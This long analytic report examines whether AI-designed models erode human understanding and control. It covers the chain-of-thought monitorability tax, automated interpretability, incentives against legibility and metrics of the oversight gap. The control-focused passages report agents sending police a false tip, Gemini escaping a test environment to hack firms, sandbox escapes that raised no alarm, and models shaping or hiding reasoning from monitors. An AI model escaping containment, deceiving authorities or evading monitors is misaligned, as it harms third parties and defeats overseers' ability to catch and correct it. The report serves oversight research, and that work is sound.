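A developer can also choose a model that has to write more, without changing the network's design. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computing power that differed by up to a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that performed equally well.

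A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the price of this swap the monitorability tax. One way to see it is to count the computing power needed to produce an answer, which is roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The larger model uses 200 trillion operations and the smaller one 320 trillion, so the tax is 60%. The real tax depends on the models and the task. The developer could instead have used the extra computing power to let the larger model think for longer, so the tax can also be measured as lost capability, which OpenAI found to be small.

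OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably departed from the trend in the others, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so the smaller model might fall further behind on less familiar work. On one test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, monitorability was very low even though these models were otherwise fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning is of little use if it leaves out the motive.

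Overseers can sometimes get more text to monitor without changing the model. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", after they had answered. The reasoning the models produced in response gave monitors more information, especially when the original reasoning had been short. The replies alone were less informative because the models did not readily disclose information to the user. This method takes extra compute only when someone asks a follow-up question.

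A smaller model is easier to monitor because it can do less in each pass and so has to write out more of its reasoning. New designs may weaken this link between size and monitorability. A looped model can have few weights and still be deep, so choosing a small model would no longer ensure that it has to write its reasoning out. As training improves, small models could also come to do as much unwritten reasoning as today's large ones. The study came nine months before Astra, and the monitorability tax may be higher for models of Astra's generation.

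### Letting AI do the interpreting

Automated interpretability uses AI to help explain a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the standard procedure. Researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, and a language model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes what the feature means. A second model uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the explanation scores.

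In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could explain circuits in 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. The agents observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by changing the component's activations. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent correctly identified the purpose of 83% of the circuits. The agents' written explanations of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

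The agents were usually good at proposing ideas and less reliable at testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of the code it ran finished without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in an addition circuit from Llama-3-8B, a model not built for the test. Researchers had already published an account of that circuit, so the agent's explanations may have come partly from its training data.

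This work suits automation because researchers can check an explanation by testing its predictions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used software to remove one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a rule describing the text where the removal made a difference. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. If the rule is good, the first restoration recovers most of the lost performance and the second recovers little. They did not count rules that applied to more than half of all text.

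The best rule passed for 37.3% of nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 12.0% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model, when judged on the text it was written from. These figures fell to 15.0% and 0.4% when the rules had to work reliably on ten new samples of text. Only testing on new text revealed that nearly all the apparent successes in the dense model were false.

The same approach could improve interpretability methods. A developer could reward an agent for inventing methods that help a second agent predict a model's behaviour with fewer resources, on tasks the first agent had never seen. But this needs tasks whose answers people can verify. Developers have no set of correct answers about whether a model has a plan it will act on months from now, so they can't score the agent on that question.

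A more serious objection is that the explanations may become too complex for people to verify. Gao and colleagues expect their own method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in capable models, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. Even simple explanations take a long time to check when there are many of them. If a sparse model had 10 million nonzero weights and software explained 15% of them, a person spending ten seconds on each explanation would need about two working years to read them all.

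*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that human experts check a random sample of an AI interpreter's explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which have already passed other tests. It also recommends testing the interpreter on features with known meanings and on features built to fool it. These checks let people estimate how often the interpreter is wrong, but because they cover only a sample, they could miss the one feature that makes a model dangerous.

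### Commitments and rules

Companies have said more about the value of legible reasoning than about what they would give up for it. In December 2025, OpenAI urged researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible. It wrote that accepting the tax "may become necessary" as models improve and the stakes rise, but did not say what level of risk would lead it to do so. In September 2026, it released Astra despite reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability. The 2025 position paper and the Frontier Model Forum also make requests that leave developers free to put other aims first. It is hard to find a leading company that has firmly promised not to release a model below some standard of legibility.

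The incentives help to explain this. Suppose legible reasoning costs a company c in computing power and lost sales, and reduces the expected harm to everyone by H. If the company would bear only a share s of that harm, acting alone pays only when:

sH > c

If a company could prevent $1 billion in harm (H) by spending $100 million (c) to keep its model understandable, but would bear only 5% of that harm (s), it would save itself just $50 million. It would lose money on the spending, even though society would gain ten times the cost. Competition weakens the incentive further. Customers may move to a rival whose model is cheaper and harder to understand, which raises c, and the rival's model may then cause the harm anyway, which lowers H.

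The argument for waiting is weaker when keeping a design understandable sacrifices little performance, or when readable reasoning helps the company itself, for example to find out why an agent keeps failing. The argument also doesn't apply to publishing measurements, which costs little. But if a new architecture performed much better, a company that was alone in rejecting it could lose a lot of business without making AI much safer overall.

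O'Keefe and Winter make a legal case for limits in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. They argue that advances in capability must not make AI less scrutable, because AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. They begin with that year's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms.

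Such cases show why a record of an agent's reasoning could matter in law. An agent might send the police a false tip because it misread a document, because it believed it was in a test, or because it meant to deceive them. The tip would look the same in all three cases, but a court deciding whether the developer should have foreseen it would want to know the reason. Written reasoning could help show the reason, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

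Lawmakers could require every developer to keep reasoning legible, which would reduce the advantage of abandoning it. Or they could make developers liable for more of the harm their agents cause and leave each company to decide whether legibility is worth the cost. The first approach needs a test of legibility that regulators can apply to unfamiliar designs. Liability needs no such test, but it applies only after the damage is done, and it gives a company less reason to be careful about harm too large for it to pay for. Either approach would be weaker if developers could move to a country without such a law.

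### Scoring a designer on legibility

Since search normally ignores legibility, an obvious remedy is to add it to the score. Draye and colleagues did something close to this for a model's weights. Their training minimises the number of attention links on condition that the prediction error stays at or below a limit τ. In practice, it looks for:

max over λ, min over θ, of [links + λ(error − τ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and λ is a penalty that can't be negative. λ rises when the error is above the limit, which shifts training toward improving performance, and falls when the error is below it, which lets training remove more links. The model becomes as sparse as training can make it while still meeting the required performance.

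An automated designer of architectures could work the same way, using a test of the trained model's legibility instead of the number of links. This would be stricter than ASI-ARCH's score, in which a large enough gain in performance can make up for a messy design. It would also evaluate the trained network, not just its code. A developer that cares most about performance could instead look for the best performance above a minimum level of legibility.

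The search would probably exploit any weakness in the measure. Drori noticed this in his own work. He began setting unused parts of the network to zero instead of to their average values because this gave smaller circuits for the same performance. He later thought that the average values might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He warns against trying only to make circuits smaller and more accurate. An automated designer would make thousands of choices like his without anyone reviewing them.

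Some of the apparent gain would be false even if the search found no trick. Suppose a measured score m is the sum of a design's true legibility v and a random error e. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the true lead of a high-scoring design over the average is, on average:

true lead = measured lead × var(v) / (var(v) + var(e))

The variance, var, measures how much the true legibility and the error each vary between designs. If they vary equally, only half of the winning design's lead is real. Even less of it would be real if the search learned which designs produce favourable errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of a similar loop, in which developers use automated interpretability to improve the models that later do the interpreting, and scores rise without any real gain in understanding.

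Better measures would be harder to game. A commenter on Drori's post recommends testing a circuit while removing other parts of the network at random or adversarially, so that the method can't pick removals whose effects cancel out. Developers could also keep some tests out of the search, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with new samples of text.

The most demanding test would be whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do in a new situation, as OpenAI's researchers did with the long list. But each circuit they explained by hand took a researcher about a day. At that rate, explaining just one circuit from each of ASI-ARCH's 1,773 designs would take about seven working years. A quicker measure could guide the search, with people testing only the five finalists, as long as their results never become part of the score that the search optimizes.

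## Which measurements would show how fast this is happening?

To measure how fast people are losing understanding and control of AI, researchers would have to repeat the same tests on each new model, and few such tests exist. Companies can say fairly precisely how much of their model development AI does, but they know much less about how well anyone understands the resulting models or how often staff would catch and correct a fault.

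### Why design is easier to measure

Companies can track the shift of design choices away from people with records they already keep. They log who or what wrote each code change and how much computing power each experiment used, so they can total both every month with little effort. Google's logs, for example, show that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement roughly doubled between April and September 2026.

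There is no similar record of how well people understand AI models. To measure this, someone has to explain part of a model and then check the explanation, which took OpenAI's researchers about a day for each circuit in their sparse models. Most results come from small models, and they can't be combined into a trend because each study used its own test. Measurements of control are somewhat better. OpenAI and AISI test monitors on frontier models, but they often instruct the models to misbehave, so the results show how much misbehavior a model can get past the monitors, but not how often it would try without being told to.

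Figures on how much of the design work AI does don't measure how well people understand or control the resulting systems. Programmers can follow the layers that ASI-ARCH's agents wrote, so AI could write all of a company's code and leave it as readable as before. People could also write every line of a program and still understand little of the network it trains, as happened with AlexNet. As for control, a company where AI writes 90% of the code and engineers test all of it may catch more faults than one where people write 90% and nobody tests anything.

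### CSET's indicators

The CSET workshop on automated AI research produced a list of 14 indicators. Toner and colleagues marked the ones that seemed especially feasible to collect now and the ones that would be especially valuable.

| Mark | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Feasible and valuable | AI completing tasks that take people a long time; measurements of how fast AI research is progressing; researchers' own impressions |
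| Valuable | AI completing "messy" tasks, such as ones with vague goals; AI learning new facts and skills as it works; the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate to AI |
| Feasible | Benchmarks for engineering; benchmarks for conducting experiments; the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones |
| Neither | Benchmarks for ideas; benchmarks for strategy and leadership; how companies divide research spending; whom they hire and lay off; which new kinds of research work people take on |

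The four kinds of benchmark cover successive levels of research, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. AI can't fully automate research until it reaches the highest level, but when the workshop report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideas or strategy. The clearest evidence might therefore arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to advance from each lower level to the next.

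Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company uses for experiments designed mainly by people with what it uses for experiments designed mainly by AI. This measure of research spending comes closest to showing who designs AI systems. The ratio would show how far the company's leaders trust AI agents to choose which experiments are worth running, but public figures for it are hard to find.

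The ratio would also depend on whether a company counts experiments or computing power. Suppose agents design 990 small experiments that use one unit of computing power each, and people design ten large ones that use 1,000 units each. The company could truthfully report that AI designed 99% of the experiments, or that the experiments AI designed used only 9% of the computing power.

None of the 14 indicators measures whether people understand the models the research produces. The closest is a suggestion to record how often people review the tasks they delegate or intervene in them.

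### Metrics for the oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, pay more attention to control. They want to track the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can raise or lower both the need for oversight and the ability to provide it. Agents increase the need if they produce more work or make more mistakes than people do, and reduce it if they make fewer. Staff may know the code in less detail when they use agents, but agents also produce extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees wouldn't accept. We therefore can't tell from a rise in automation alone whether the gap between the need and the ability has grown.

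Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics.

| Where the data would come from | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how AI, people and mixed teams compare on such tasks; how often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much time it saves them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
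| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of review; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company accounts and rules | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how a company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

The defects metric comes closest to measuring the gap. A company would randomly sample AI's output, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record how closely people reviewed each piece, whether it had a defect, and when someone found it. Suppose 2% of the changes that engineers read in full this spring later turn out to have a serious defect, and the figure for the autumn is 4%. The level of review stayed the same, so AI's work now needs more oversight than it did. A fall would be harder to interpret because, as Chan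 and colleagues point out, existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. A low count could therefore mean that reviewers don't know what to look for.

Other metrics, such as computing's share of spending, are easier to collect but more ambiguous. If a company spends $800 million on computing for research and $200 million on everything else, that share is 80%. One extra $1 billion training run would raise it to 90%, even if AI did no more of the research than before.

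Many of these metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of them internally, and might understate their automation if they feared regulation. Outside evaluators can help, but only as far as a company allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a great deal of internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But in METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

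### METR's time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known measure of pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The no-CoT horizon is defined the same way, but it tests models without written reasoning, while METR lets them write out as much reasoning as they need.

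The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

Time horizons measure capability, so they can't show a loss of understanding or control, but their growth does show how little time there is to develop oversight tools. Young's sparse autoencoder for a recurrent model's state appeared about 29 months after the first Mamba models. If overseers had to wait that long for a tool at the current pace, time horizons would double eight times in the meantime.

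The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reason is that an error which multiplies every human time by the same factor c cancels out when we count doublings:

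log₂(ch₂ / ch₁) = log₂(h₂ / h₁)

If the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, the timing error would vary with task length and wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Long horizons are also expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With too few long tasks, horizon estimates become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

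It isn't clear how far the trend applies to other research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. This task belongs to the third rung of CSET's ladder, which lacked benchmarks in January. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

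Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's horizons with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real research tasks are messier than test tasks. If Naam is right that the gap is also widening, METR's doubling time overstates how fast companies can hand research over to AI.

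### What the main measures show now

The table gives recent values for nine measures. A rise is good news in some measures and bad news in others.

| Measure | What it tracks | Latest value | What a rise would mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code changes that people steered | Design | About 88% at Google, September 2026 | People are making more of the decisions | Someone can steer a change without reading it |
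| Share of experiments designed by AI | Design | Public figures are hard to find | Companies trust agents to choose what to study | Counting experiments and counting computing power can give opposite impressions |
| METR's time horizon | Pace of capability | Up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | AI can take over longer pieces of work | Most of the tasks are software tasks with checkable answers |
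| Share of weights that a written rule explains on new text | Understanding | 15.0% in OpenAI's sparse model, 0.4% in a small dense one | Software can explain more of a network | Both models are tiny, and frontier models may differ |
| Opaque serial depth | Room for unreadable reasoning | At most 17,000 operations in the open reasoning models tested | Models have room for longer unwritten reasoning | A model may not use the room it has |
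| No-CoT time horizon | Control, through monitoring | About 40 minutes for Astra, December 2026 | Models can do more without writing anything a monitor could read | The model may remember answers; ability isn't the same as habit |
| CoT controllability | Control, through monitoring | 60.9% for Astra in OpenAI's test, 93% in AISI's | Models can shape the text that monitors read | Following a formatting rule may be easier or harder than hiding a goal |
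| Escapes that raise no alarm | Control | 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 in AISI's weakest sandbox | Monitors miss more | Researchers told the model to escape |
| Defects in AI's work at a fixed level of review | Control | Public figures are hard to find | The same review is no longer enough | Nobody may notice the defects |

The 60.9% on OpenAI's controllability test dates from September. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, so that figure no longer describes the company's newest model. Because developers release models this often, each measurement should include its date.

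Almost every row also comes from a different organisation, which tested a different set of models. To see whether a change in design precedes a loss of control, researchers would need several of these measures for the same models over several releases.

### What the jump to 40 minutes predicts

The no-CoT horizon shows how much a forecast can depend on the cause of a rise. AISI's figures rose from at most about 6 minutes before Astra to about 40 with it, which is 2.7 doublings. A simple forecast for t months later is:

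h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is the horizon today and T is the doubling time. The cause of the jump affects both numbers.

If the jump came from a one-off change of architecture, the horizon starts at 40 minutes and returns to Greenblatt's doubling time of about nine months. If it marks a new trend, the doubling time T depends on how long the rise took. If the 2.7 doublings took a year, T is 4.4 months, and if they took six months, T is 2.2 months. If Astra remembered some of the test problems, the true starting point is below 40 minutes, and the table assumes that the old pace resumes in that case too.

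| Cause of the jump | True horizon at Astra's release | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| One-off architectural step | 40 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| New trend, if the rise took a year | 40 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| New trend, if the rise took six months | 40 minutes | 30 hours |
| Contamination accounts for half of the doublings | 15 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Contamination accounts for all of them | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |

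All five forecasts start from the same two measurements, but the highest is more than 100 times the lowest. Across that range, overseers could face anything from a model that must write down any work longer than a quick calculation to one that could do several days' work without writing anything down.

Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the problems and has a chance p of solving each of the others. Its success rate is then:

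c + (1 − c)p

With β = 1 in the horizon formula, a model whose true horizon is 6 minutes solves about 13% of 40-minute problems. To get half of them right, it would have to remember the answers to about 43%. With β = 0.5, which means success falls more slowly as problems get longer, it would have to remember about 31%. Both would be large leaks, and OpenAI's own tests also showed a gain in unwritten reasoning. But a smaller leak could still matter. If Astra remembered 20% of the answers and β is 1, its true horizon is 24 minutes rather than 40.

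The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate the jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If mathematics without written reasoning follows the same pattern, Astra made most of its gain in the easier range, and the next 2.7 doublings will take longer. The pattern may not carry over, because METR's tasks involve software and allow written reasoning.

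Later models can help separate these explanations. GPT-6.2 came out about two and a half months after Astra. If OpenAI kept the architecture the same, the new version of Astra should have a horizon of about 48 minutes after a one-off step, 59 minutes on the slower new trend, or 87 minutes on the faster one. Only the faster trend would stand out this early, because 48 and 59 differ by a factor of about 1.2, while AISI's two estimates for the original Astra, 30.9 and 40 minutes, differ by a factor of about 1.3. Testing both models on problems that people wrote after the models' training ended would deal with contamination.

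Even a clear return to the old pace would be only partly reassuring, because developers can repeat an architectural step. If they added more loops to each new model, for instance, the series of steps would look just like a trend.

### The missing experiment

None of these measures separates the effect of who designed a model from the effect of how capable it is. To test this most directly, researchers would train human-designed and AI-designed models on the same data, with the same computing power, to the same level of capability, and apply the same interpretability tools to both groups. Published results from such an experiment are hard to find.

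The matching is difficult, because two designs that get the same data and computing power rarely end up equally capable. Researchers could get round this by training each design at several sizes and plotting its interpretability score I against its prediction error L. They would then compare the two groups at the same error:

difference = I_people(L) − I_AI(L)

If the difference is clearly above zero, AI-designed models are harder to understand than equally capable human-designed ones, as the thesis predicts. If the two curves match and both fall as the models improve, capability better explains the loss of interpretability.

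One pair of models wouldn't be enough, since designs by people also differ among themselves. A common rule of thumb for how many designs each group needs is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the average difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers would need about 16 designs of each kind to detect a d of 1, and 64 of each to detect a d of 0.5. ASI-ARCH alone produced 105 designs that beat its human baselines at 340 million parameters, but designs from one search resemble one another, so they count for less than 105 independent ones. Finding 64 comparable human designs may be harder.

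A tool might fail on a model because its components are unfamiliar rather than because AI designed it. The experiment should therefore include human designs with unfamiliar components and AI designs with familiar ones. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning the tools for each model, and the people who write the explanations shouldn't know which models AI designed. A fair score would measure how well the explanations predict each model's behaviour on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used this test to expose false successes in a dense model.

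Such an experiment would be affordable at a few hundred million parameters, but models of that size can't show whether people would lose control of a frontier system. The experiment would also cover only architecture. A variant could start from two copies of one trained model and have people design the rewards for one and agents the rewards for the other. That version might reveal more about control, given how much reinforcement learning seems to have affected Astra's controllability.

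### Evidence that both camps can explain away

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the argument about pace, because both sides can dismiss contrary evidence as temporary. People who expect fast progress can dismiss a weakness as a software problem. When AI takes over more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them quickly only brings the next obstacle sooner. If no obstacle has appeared, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet.

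METR's November results fit both views. Someone who expects fast progress can point to the 27 hours and assume that judgement will improve later, as coding did, while a sceptic can cite the useless evaluations and argue that poor judgement is the obstacle.

There is a similar dispute over whether progress at Anthropic has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the results from Anthropic's internal models rule that out. People outside the company can't check the strongest evidence for either reading because Anthropic redacted it.

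A small change in a metric can also have large consequences. By Amdahl's law, if a company automates 95% of its research and the automated work takes no time, its research can go at most 20 times faster. If it automates 99%, the limit rises to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically but barely show in the data.

Publishing numerical forecasts beforehand makes results harder to explain away. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was much too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, but it had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. Forecasts of oversight would also need a fixed test. People who attribute the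 loss of monitorability to capability and people who attribute it to architecture could each state now what controllability score they expect from the next model that is more capable but has the same architecture.
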